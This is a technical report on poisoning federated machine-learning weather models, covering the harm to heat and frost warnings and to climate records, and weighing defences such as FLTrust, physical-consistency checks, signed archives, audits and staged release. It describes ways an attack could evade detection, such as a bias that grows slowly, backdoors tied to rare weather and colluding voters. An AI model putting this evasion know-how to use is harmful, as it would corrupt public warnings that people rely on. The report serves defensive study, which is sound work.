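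This estimate covers whole plans, which can include home visits and hospital preparations as well as warnings. *Lethal Heat and Humidity Events* notes that it is generally difficult in such evaluations to isolate the effect of one measure among many. Sweden, Finland, Czechia and Poland had alert systems with no follow-up actions, yet Urban and colleagues found no significant difference between basic and advanced plans. Either the alert itself provides much of the benefit, or the data were too limited to show the difference.

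Other estimates for Europe are lower. *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems* covers 23 studies of heat warnings and related measures. Their estimates of deaths avoided in Europe range from 2% to 23%, and some of the studies were inconclusive.

Santé publique France attributes 1,918 deaths to heat during the heatwaves of 2025. If the French plan prevented 25.2% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, about 650 more people would have died without it. This is a rough upper estimate of the deaths that poisoned forecasts could have caused in those heatwaves. The actual number would be lower, because poisoned forecasts would not cause officials to miss every alert and some parts of the plan work without one. Warnings also address only some heat deaths, because about 70% of those in France in the summers of 2014 to 2025 occurred outside the officially defined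 heatwaves.

Evidence from the United States is less favourable to warnings. Urban and colleagues cite two studies of National Weather Service alerts that had inconclusive results. *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization* (Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues, 2026) examined 443,106 adult visits to two emergency departments in San Diego County during the warm seasons of 2012 to 2023. After accounting for temperature, the study found 2.1% more visits on days with a heat advisory, the milder type of alert. The increase doesn't prove that advisories fail, since they may encourage people with symptoms to seek help.

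For 2012 to 2016, the researchers also checked each alert against the temperature that followed. Alerts were seldom false, but many days exceeded the threshold without an alert. Whether an alert was correct made little overall difference to the number of emergency visits, though this may not apply to hotter places because most of the patients lived near the coast, where temperatures are mild. The study does show that missed alerts are common even when nobody has tampered with a forecast.

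### False alarms and lost trust

A warm bias would cause false heat warnings. On a day when the temperature is 1 K below the threshold, a bias of +0.22 K would raise the chance of a false warning from 31% to 35%, and a bias of +1.9 K would raise it to 67%. With a threshold at the 99.5th percentile and the same 4 K spread as before, the larger bias would make forecasts reach the threshold 3.6 times as often.

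Too many alerts could exhaust staff and lead people to ignore later ones. According to Santé publique France's *The changing nature of heat waves poses a challenge*, how to set thresholds that lead to effective action without triggering alerts too often is an open question.

There is less evidence of harm from false alarms than from forecasts that are too mild. Luque-García and colleagues suggest that a false alert may even reduce emergency visits, because people take precautions. Shrader and colleagues found no clear effect on deaths when hot-day forecasts were too hot. But both studies measured short-term effects, and trust may take longer to decline. Shrader and colleagues also found that forecasts seemed to influence deaths less in counties where forecasts were usually less accurate, though these estimates are noisy. They think people there may find forecasts less useful.

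### An error over one city

In the European experiment, five poisoned clients created a hot patch the size of two average French departments, where forecasts were roughly 12 K too warm. An error that large over a city in summer would trigger false heat alerts on many ordinary days, and forecasters would soon notice.

A cold patch would be more dangerous because it could prevent a warning for one city while barely changing the national average. Forecasters would have a reasonable chance of spotting it on a map, since one department at yellow among neighbours at orange would look odd, but they might attribute a bias of only 1 or 2 K to local weather. Nobody appears to have tested a cold patch on a federated model.

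### Missed frost

For frost, the dangerous error is a forecast that is too warm. Growers can protect blossom with heaters or water sprinklers, but they have to prepare before the temperature falls. If the true minimum is −1 °C, the earlier calculation, applied in reverse, gives a probability of 0.69 that an unbiased forecast shows frost. A bias of +0.22 K lowers this probability to 0.65, and a bias of +1.9 K lowers it to 0.33.

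A careful grower would protect a crop before the forecast minimum fell to 0 °C. If protection costs €1,000 for the night and frost would destroy a crop worth €20,000, protection is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 5%. With errors of 2.03 K, a forecast minimum of 3 °C means a 7% chance of frost, so the grower should protect the crop. If poisoning raised the forecast to 4.9 °C, the chance would appear to be 0.8% and the grower would do nothing. If it raised the forecast only to 3.22 °C, the chance would still appear to be above 5% and the grower would protect the crop.

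Chichifoi and colleagues mention frost prediction as a use that local errors could harm, but they did not test it. A cold bias like the one they tested would mainly cause growers to pay for frost protection they did not need. A backdoor limited to the few nights a year with damaging spring frost would be harder to find than a constant warm bias.

### Whether a bias attack could hide warming

Chichifoi and colleagues write that their bias attack illustrates how someone could hide warming trends, but they measured the average error of short-range forecasts and did not calculate a trend. The next table gives the trend, calculated as the slope of the best-fitting straight line, for an invented 30-year series in which the climate warms by 0.3 K per decade.

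| Error in the series | Apparent trend (K per decade) |
|---|---|
| None | +0.30 |
| −1.9 K in every year | +0.30 |
| −0.22 K in the last 15 years | +0.19 |
| −1.9 K in the last 15 years | −0.65 |
| Cold bias that grows by 0.3 K per decade | 0 |

A constant bias leaves the trend unchanged. Climate scientists usually compare each year with the average of a reference period, which also removes a constant error. A bias that begins midway through the record can reduce or reverse the fitted trend, but a bias of 1.9 K would appear as a sudden drop. A step of 0.22 K would be harder to see in one series, though scientists could look for it by comparing neighbouring stations. To hide the warming without a step, an attacker would have to increase the bias by about 0.03 K every year for decades.

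An attack on climate records would also have to change the data that scientists use to calculate temperature trends. They use station and satellite observations and reanalyses, and do not normally use archived three-hour forecasts. Chichifoi and colleagues describe the CERRA reanalysis they used as suitable for studying climate trends, but a client in a federation would hold only a copy of its maps. Changing that copy could harm the model that the client trains, but would not alter the original reanalysis.

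The claim becomes more plausible if scientists use a poisoned model to produce the climate record. Suppose a future reanalysis takes its first estimate of each map from a model with a bias of −1.9 K. After one correction, a bias of −0.38 K remains where observations remove 80% of the error, and −1.33 K remains where they remove 30%. If a region moved from poor to good station coverage over the decades, the shrinking cold bias would add 0.95 K of false warming, so an attacker who wanted to hide warming there would need a warm bias instead.

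The direction of the bias also matters in climate reconstructions. If a poisoned model filled gaps in the early part of a record, a cold bias would make the past look too cold and exaggerate the warming since then, while a warm bias would hide some of that warming. The cold bias from the experiment would hide warming only if it affected the later part of the record more than the earlier part.

A bias could distort seasonal forecasts without changing any climate record. Suppose an uncorrupted model forecasts that next summer will be 0.5 K warmer than normal, with an uncertainty of 1 K. The chance of a warmer-than-normal summer is then 69%. A bias of −0.22 K would lower it to 61%, and one of −1.9 K would lower it to 8%. Forecasters can remove such an error by comparing the new forecast with the same model's forecasts for past years, but this would fail if they had made the past forecasts with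 an earlier, uncorrupted version.

A fault that appears only in hot weather could also weaken the warming trend in climate projections. If a model predicted temperatures 1.9 K too low on days above 30 °C, and the number of such days rose from 10 to 20 per summer, the error in the summer average would grow from −0.21 to −0.41 K, and the projection would understate summer warming by about 0.2 K.

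## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Weather services and coordinators can check for tampering at every step from measurement to published forecast. These checks work well against large errors at single stations and against a large constant bias. They are much weaker against a small bias, a change to a whole archive or a backdoor that depends on rare weather. Meteorologists have tested the checks on observations using real weather data, but most tests of server-side defences used images or other data unrelated to weather.

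### Checks on observations

Weather services check readings mainly to find faulty instruments, but the same checks can catch some tampering. This checking is harder for the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) because it uses readings from thousands of private weather stations. According to a presentation by Randriamampianina, the institute has used them since March 2018 to adjust the temperature forecasts on its public site, Yr.

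Båserud, Lussana and colleagues (2020), in *TITAN automatic spatial quality control of meteorological in-situ observations*, describe the software that checks the readings every hour. For temperature, its main tests are these:

- Range: the software rejects readings below −50 °C or above 40 °C.
- Neighbours: it compares each reading with at least four others in a 3 km box, after adjusting for elevation, and rejects it if it is more than two standard deviations from their average.
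- Spatial consistency: it predicts each reading from the other stations in an area of about 100 × 100 km. It rejects the reading if the squared difference from the prediction is too many times larger than the expected error variance.
- Isolation: it flags lower-grade stations with fewer than five neighbours within 15 km.

The limit in the spatial consistency test depends on the station. For private stations, it is 4 times the variance if the reading is too warm and 8 times if it is too cold, because many private thermometers stand in the sun or close to buildings. The limit is 12 times the variance for official stations that meet WMO standards. If the variance is 1 K², the software rejects a private reading that is more than 2 K too warm but accepts an official one that is up to 3.5 K off. The looser limit for official stations is sensible for detecting faults, since their instruments are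 more reliable, but less suitable for detecting tampering, which can happen at an official station, as the Paris case suggests.

On average, the checks remove 21% of the measurements. MET Norway can tolerate this loss because so many remain, but a sparse network could not. Some rejected readings may also be correct. A station in a valley full of cold air can differ sharply from its neighbours, and growers need such readings for frost forecasts.

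In *A spatial consistency test for the quality control of meteorological observations*, Båserud and Lussana (2021) tested a later version of the spatial test on 17 official Norwegian stations. The test alone found about 50 of the 75 temperature readings that MET Norway's full quality control had corrected at these stations in 2020. Several of the readings it missed were wrong by only 0.1 to 0.3 °C, and a separate test had caught them because the instrument kept repeating the same value.

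The researchers then added errors of known size to readings from February 2020, usually at two stations at a time. The test found almost none of the errors of 0.1 and 0.5 °C, partly because its settings tolerate differences of up to 1 °C. With the strictest threshold, it found nearly all the 5 °C errors. For errors of 2 or 3 °C, the share it found depended heavily on the threshold. The strictest threshold also wrongly flagged 3% of sound readings, against less than 1% for the others. For 17 stations reporting hourly, that is about 12 false alarms a day. The test worked less well at rural stations, which have fewer stations nearby.

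These results are encouraging for detecting tampering with one thermometer. They provide little evidence about detecting errors in an archive where every reading is 2 °C too low, because each station would still agree with its neighbours. A member could find that error by comparing its data with stations across the border or with an independent weather model. Titan can compare readings with model output, but the 2020 version had no test for sudden jumps over time. Båserud and colleagues called this a limitation and planned to add such a test.

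### Signed records and physical security

Quality control cannot catch changes made to the data afterwards, but a cryptographic hash can reveal them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one temperature gives a different code. A digital signature shows who approved a given version of the file.

Security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend both methods in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They advise organisations to sign the original data, have each person sign any revision they make, and record all changes in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should stop training and audit the whole database.

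Checking data against signed hashes would work well against an intruder who lowered the values in the target maps of a finished archive. It would be especially easy for a member that trains on a copy of an open reanalysis, if the publisher also provided the hashes. The checks take little computing, but staff have to protect the signing keys and document every legitimate correction.

A signature cannot show that a reading was accurate when it was taken. If someone warms a thermometer, the station will sign the false value. Fences, cameras and a second thermometer a short distance away address that problem, but they may be affordable only for an airport and not for hundreds of remote stations. Signatures also offer little protection against a dishonest member that holds its own keys.

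### What the coordinator has to take on trust

In a federation, each member runs these checks on its own data, and the coordinator has to trust the results. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a British government article written with the US standards institute NIST, explains that the organisation training the model may not know whether the data are in the right format. If one weather service stored temperatures in Celsius and the others in kelvin, the coordinator would see only a strange update.

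Sikha Pentyala, one of the winners of a British–American competition for privacy-preserving systems, says in an interview in the article that there is very little research on cleaning and preparing data that the researcher cannot see. The competition avoided this problem by giving all participants clean data in an agreed format, with the same distribution and no poisoning.

Secure input validation could narrow the gap by having each member prove cryptographically that its contribution meets an agreed rule, such as a range limit, without revealing the contribution itself. In late 2024, much of this research was not yet available in practical software libraries. A range limit would also do little against the bias attack, because a map that is 2 K too cold contains almost no impossible temperatures.

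### Testing updates on trusted data

The coordinator can judge updates better if it holds some data that it knows to be sound. A well-known method, FLTrust, uses a small trusted dataset in every round. The version in *Federated Art Chase* works as follows:

1. The coordinator trains a copy of the shared model on the trusted data, which gives a reference update.
2. It scores each client's update by how closely its direction matches the reference. Updates that point away from the reference score zero.
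3. It rescales each update to the length of the reference, so that no client gains influence by sending a large one.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, with the scores as weights.

Suppose a temperature model has an offset that is already correct at 0 and a second parameter that must rise by 1. The reference update and the updates from eight honest clients are all (0, 1). A client whose targets are 2 K too cold sends (−2, 1). This update scores 0.45, and rescaling shortens it to (−0.89, 0.45). The shared offset then moves by −0.05 K, compared with −0.22 K under a plain average. In the next round, the poisoned client's update scores zero because it would lower the offset further, while the trusted data push it back up.

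However, an honest mountain service that really needed an offset of −2 K would send the same update and get the same low score. *KeTS* (2025) and *FoggyTrust* (2026) both describe how FLTrust treats honest clients as outliers because their data differ from the trusted set. Both papers propose rival methods, which gives their authors a reason to stress the problem, but the mechanism is plausible and regional weather is a clear case of it.

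*XFED* (2026) reports that, in experiments with classifiers, FLTrust was the most consistent defence against every attack tested, even when 30% of clients were malicious. But accuracy on a dataset of purchases fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the researchers made FLTrust's trusted dataset less balanced.

Other methods test each client's model directly. *GuardFed* (2025) describes several in which the server measures performance on clean data that it holds. For weather, the coordinator could test each model on trusted maps of that client's region. A model trained on correct mountain data should do well on trusted mountain maps, whereas one trained on false targets should be about 2 K too cold. The coordinator could then tell whether an unusual client has unusual weather or bad data, which it cannot do from the updates alone.

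Evaluators should map errors as well as average them. In a single client's model, a false 45 °C patch could add about 35 K in one corner, which would be obvious on a map, but a backdoor might leave no trace. If its trigger occurs on 1% of days, a trusted set of 100 randomly chosen days has a 37% chance of containing no trigger days. With 300 days the chance falls to 5%, but one or two bad days could still be mistaken for ordinary forecast errors.

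Open reanalyses cover every region of Europe, so the coordinator of a weather federation could get trusted data from them. It would need only a modest sample, far less than the decades of maps used for training. Private radar networks have a stronger reason to federate, but they would find it harder to give their coordinator trusted data.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a poisoned weather federation, and results from other fields need some caution. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to poison anyway, and about 40% used only simplistic attacks. Huang and Dong of the University of Liverpool say in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) that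 defences are also hard to compare because researchers lack a shared formal description of what an attacker can do.

A coordinator without trusted data has to rely on robust aggregation or limit the size of each update. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) notes that determined attackers can get past robust aggregation, and that limiting the size of updates or adding noise to them usually makes the model less accurate and gives only partial protection.

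### Physical checks

Chichifoi and colleagues suggest that future defences could use physical constraints such as spatial continuity and temporal smoothness. They tested neither, but simple calculations show what such checks might detect in their two attacks.

At the edge of the hot patch, neighbouring points 5.5 km apart would differ by about 35 K on an average day. Titan's elevation adjustment assumes that air cools by 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a cliff would have to be more than 5 km high to explain this difference. The patch also stays at exactly 45 °C day and night, which a test for unchanging values would flag. The shared model's forecasts might have softer edges than the false targets, so a test for sharp edges would work best on the training data or on each client's own model.

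The bias attack leaves no edges, but it distorts how temperature changes over time. It lowers only the target maps, so every training example contains an extra drop of 2 K in three hours. One such drop is ordinary on any evening, but over whole days the rises and falls should nearly cancel, and an average drop of 2 K every three hours would mean cooling by 16 K a day. A member could find this drift in its archive within minutes. The coordinator could look for it by running each client's model on true maps from all hours of the day.

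An attacker who lowered the inputs and targets together would pass this test. That attack would probably do less harm, because the model would still learn nearly correct changes from one map to the next.

These checks take little computation and don't require deciding which clients are unusual. Their main drawback is false alarms, since fronts, coasts and mountain valleys naturally produce sharp differences. Someone would also have to tune the thresholds on real maps. Båserud and colleagues chose their limit for the neighbour check by trial and error, and say thresholds should ideally be based on several years of statistics.

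### The conflict with secure aggregation

The coordinator must see individual updates to test them, and secure aggregation prevents this. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) defines secure aggregation as letting the server read only the combined result, not each client's contribution. Federations use it because an update can reveal something about the client's data.

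One common design hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose A, B and C want to send 0, 0 and −2. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one partner adds and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 7 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 9 for B and C, the coordinator might receive 11, 2 and −15. These add up to −2, the correct total, so plain averaging still works. But their median, 2, is meaningless, and the coordinator cannot tell that C was the source of the bias.

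*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites two partial solutions. PEAR calculates how similar the updates are while they remain encrypted. FedGT borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples and tests the mixtures. For example, a coordinator could arrange nine clients in a 3 × 3 grid and see only the total for each row and column. One biased client would make one row and one column unusual, and the coordinator could identify it as the client where they cross. Two biased clients in different rows and columns would leave four suspects, and regional differences would make the biased clients even harder to identify.

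Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, seven offer secure aggregation, but only two of those, IBM's platform and Flower, also offer a robust aggregation rule. The list does not show whether users can switch on both at once.

Official advice contains the same tension. The NSA guide recommends secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation, for training. It also recommends removing suspicious data before training, which only the members can do in a federation.

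Weather services that mostly hold open data would lose little by showing their updates to the coordinator, and would gain a way to find a corrupted archive. Secure aggregation makes more sense for private radar owners who regard their data as property. These owners could also choose a coordinator they all trust and require it by contract to keep the updates confidential.

### Voting on models in the Newcastle prototype

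*Decentralized Weather Forecasting via Distributed Machine Learning and Blockchain-Based Model Validation* (Umar, Abadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from Newcastle University that replaces the central coordinator with a vote. The prototype is built around a blockchain, a shared record that participants cannot secretly rewrite.

Each client trains a model on its own weather data and uploads the model to a file network, where the file's hash serves as its address. Other clients with at least 10 reputation points then score the model, and each client's reputation determines the weight of its score. If the model's weighted average score is higher than the current main model's, it becomes the new main model for everyone. The submitter's reputation also rises or falls with the score.

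The system therefore selects one model instead of averaging them, so honest clients' models do not dilute a poisoned model that wins the vote. Suppose three honest voters with 10 points each rate the poisoned model 2 out of 10, while two colluding voters with 30 points each rate it 9. Its average rating, weighted by these points, is 6.7, so it would replace a main model rated 6.

Most of the evaluation concerned the software. The program that runs the vote passed all 20 tests after the team fixed several faults, including one that miscalculated scores. In simulations, large numbers of new accounts with low reputation could not sway the result. These are useful findings about the voting rules, but they do not show whether voters can recognise a poisoned forecast model.

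The forecasting results are weak. The researchers report an average RMSE of 2.05, which is hard to interpret because it combines several weather variables with different units. Leftover test code trained the model on temperature, whatever it was supposed to predict. When the team tried to correct this, some errors rose into the thousands, so they kept the old code. The abstract states that the system improves forecast accuracy, but the paper doesn't compare it with another system.

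Umar and colleagues mark the component for testing models as not yet implemented, and they report no experiments with poisoned models. They also acknowledge that colluding clients could inflate their reputations and get a bad model adopted. A central owner still appoints the administrators who register new clients, so members must trust that owner much as they would trust a coordinator.

The most useful part of the design for a weather federation may be the permanent record of which model was in use on any day and who had approved it. A small group of institutions could get much the same benefit from a signed log, without a blockchain.

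### Verification against independent observations

Before putting a shared model into service, users can compare its forecasts with measurements that no member supplied for training. According to WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, rigorous verification is essential before weather services use AI products operationally. WMO's expert bodies are developing ways to compare AI and physics-based systems by accuracy, physical consistency and performance across regions and events.

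How long a bias takes to detect depends on its size and on the ordinary forecast errors. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation σ, the average of n errors has a standard error of σ/√n. A bias b equals two standard errors when

n = (2σ / b)²

If σ is 2.03 K, the clean model's RMSE in the European experiment, a bias of 0.22 K equals two standard errors after about 340 comparisons, and a bias of 1.9 K does so after about five. The chance of detection is then still only about one half, because random errors can make the measured bias smaller than the true one. Four times as many comparisons make the bias equal to four standard errors and raise the chance of detection to about 98%.

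| Fault | Bias in the overall average (K) | Comparisons for two standard errors | Comparisons for four standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 K everywhere | 1.9 | 5 | 18 |
| 0.22 K everywhere | 0.22 | 340 | 1,360 |
| 5 K on 1% of days | 0.05 | 6,600 | 26,400 |
| 2 K in one of 100 areas | 0.02 | 41,000 | 165,000 |

Real forecast errors are correlated from one day to the next. If a forecast is too warm today because a high-pressure system is stronger than expected, it will probably be too warm tomorrow as well. If the correlation is 0.5 between successive days and halves with each additional day, the calculation gives three times as many days, or about 14 days for the larger bias and almost three years for the smaller.

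Using more stations shortens the search for a bias, but not in proportion to their number. If the errors at any two of 100 stations have a correlation of 0.3, one day's readings from all of them contain about as much information as three independent readings. Using all 100 would then shorten the search for the 0.22 K bias from 340 days to about 100, if errors on different days were independent.

Users can test the model without waiting for new weather by running it on several past years and comparing the results with station records, as long as those records did not come from the archives under suspicion. This makes a small constant bias much easier to find before release than afterwards.

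Comparing the forecast with a physics-based one for the same hour can also save time, because the two often make the same errors. If the differences between them normally have a standard deviation of 0.8 K, a new shift of 0.22 K reaches two standard errors after about 53 independent comparisons. Thermometer readings are still needed to determine which forecast is wrong. WMO describes physics-based models as important for judging whether AI results are scientifically plausible.

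An overall average detects local faults poorly. In the table, a 2 K error in one of 100 areas barely changes the average, but a separate check of that area would need only about four comparisons to detect it. If all 100 areas were checked separately, a limit of two standard errors would produce about five false alarms even if nothing were wrong. Raising the limit to 3.5 standard errors would reduce the expected number to about 0.05, but each area would then need about 13 comparisons.

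Conditional faults are harder to detect because the analyst does not know the condition in advance. An analyst who happened to isolate days with strong easterly winds in winter would need only about three of them to find a 5 K error. But there are many other ways to sort the weather, and checking each one adds false alarms. According to NIST, monitoring a model's standard scores usually reveals attacks that cause general damage, but faults aimed at a few cases are notoriously hard to defend against. Most tools for finding backdoors were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern, which is very different from a trigger such as wind direction.

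### Local bias correction

A weather service can remove a steady error without knowing the cause. The simplest method subtracts the average error of recent forecasts at each station. If the last 30 forecasts for a town were 1.9 K too cold on average, the service adds 1.9 K to the next one.

The correction also has some random error. With independent errors of 2.03 K, a 30-day average is uncertain by 0.37 K. This matters little for the larger bias, where correction would lower the RMSE from 2.78 to 2.06 K. For the 0.22 K bias, correction would raise the RMSE slightly, from 2.04 to 2.06 K, and would lower it only with more than about 85 days of data.

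The correction also depends on thermometer readings that nobody has tampered with. If someone warms the town's sensor, the correction will raise later temperature forecasts. It also does not help against a backdoor, because an average over ordinary days does not show how the model will behave on the rare day that triggers it.

Local correction requires few resources and fits well with existing practice at weather services, such as MET Norway's use of station readings on Yr. Retraining the shared model on local data can correct more complicated errors, and it removed most of the damage in the household energy experiment. Both methods should use data independent of the suspect archive.

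### Staged release and rollback

A federation can limit the harm from an undetected fault by introducing each new model gradually. Forecasters might first run it beside the existing system without publishing its forecasts, then use it in one region, and only later rely on it for warnings. Similarly, forecasters in a WMO pilot in Malawi produce AI forecasts, compare them with existing ones and judge whether they are useful for early warnings. The pilot is meant to assess a new tool, but the comparison would also expose a large bias.

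A month of parallel running would probably reveal a bias of 1.9 K but not one of 0.22 K. If a backdoor's trigger occurred independently on 1% of days, there would be a 74% chance that it never appeared in that month. The trial should therefore include past cases of extreme heat, cold and storms. Delaying the new model also has a downside if it is better than the old one.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the shared model after a fault appears. The federation has to keep those versions, and preferably every client's updates, to find out when the fault began. Storage is a minor expense, since nine clients sending 21-megabyte updates over 100 rounds produce about 19 gigabytes. Secure aggregation would prevent the coordinator from keeping individual updates, leaving only the shared models.

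Rolling back to the round before the poisoning also discards what honest members contributed later, so they would have to repeat that training without the corrupted client. Forecasting services would also need to reset any local bias correction. If a service had been adding 1.9 K to offset the poisoned model's cold bias and kept doing so after the rollback, its forecasts would become 1.9 K too warm.

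### Agreements, audits and incident reports

The technical checks need rules about who performs them and what happens when one fails. There seems to be no official guidance specifically for weather federations, but some general advice applies. In the NSA guide, the agencies suggest that organisations require suppliers of data and models to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. The agencies also list regular security audits and incident response planning among the tasks for a system in use.

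A membership agreement could require each member to describe its quality control, sign its archive and protect access to its training software. The agreement should also fix or cap each member's weight, so that nobody can gain influence by reporting a false number of examples. It should specify who may suspend a member and how that member can appeal, because an honest service with unusual weather may look suspicious.

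An auditor could visit a member, compare a sample of the archive with original station records, and repeat one round of training. If the software, starting parameters and random settings were the same, the new update should closely match the one the member sent. These checks would expose many forms of model poisoning. Audits take staff time and require members to show their data to someone, though not necessarily the coordinator. They would be realistic for nine institutions but not for thousands of private stations.

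Members need to report incidents because they usually have the evidence, as Météo-France did in the Paris case. An agreement could require them to report suspected tampering promptly, with the stations and dates involved, even before they know the cause. The coordinator could then hold back that member's updates and warn the others.

The NSA guide suggests that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift in the data, and an abrupt one from an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, but a replaced thermometer can also cause a sudden jump in weather data, and a patient attacker could increase a bias slowly. After detecting a fault, investigators may be able to trace it to particular training examples, a technique that NIST calls poison forensics. In a federation, they would need the cooperation of the member that holds those examples, since they never left its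 computers.

A weather service that joins a federation should remain responsible for the forecasts it issues. WMO holds that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output and turning it into action, and that national services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings.

### Combinations against a bias, a patch and a backdoor

The most promising combination of safeguards against a constant bias is a test of each client's model on trusted data from its own region, followed by a run on several past years before release. Local correction can then remove much of the remaining bias. The trimmed mean stopped this attack in the European experiment, but there is no theoretical reason to expect it to do so when most clients are poisoned. A bias of about 0.2 K could still go unnoticed for months in daily use, although it would do the least harm.

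To find a hot patch, coordinators should map the errors and test for impossible differences between neighbouring points. Both checks should quickly find a 35 K error in the training data or in a client's model. A patch only 1 or 2 K too warm or too cold would be harder to distinguish from local weather, and coordinators would need to compare it with readings from stations inside the area. They should not rely on the trimmed mean against this attack, since it made the damage much worse when one or three clients were poisoned.

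Preventing a backdoor is more promising than detecting one. Signed archives, restricted access and having an auditor repeat the training make a backdoor harder to plant. Tests on many kinds of rare weather may find one before release. If they don't, the best remaining protection is probably an independent physics-based forecast and a forecaster who investigates when it disagrees with the model's forecast. No published test shows that this combination would catch a backdoor in a federated weather model.
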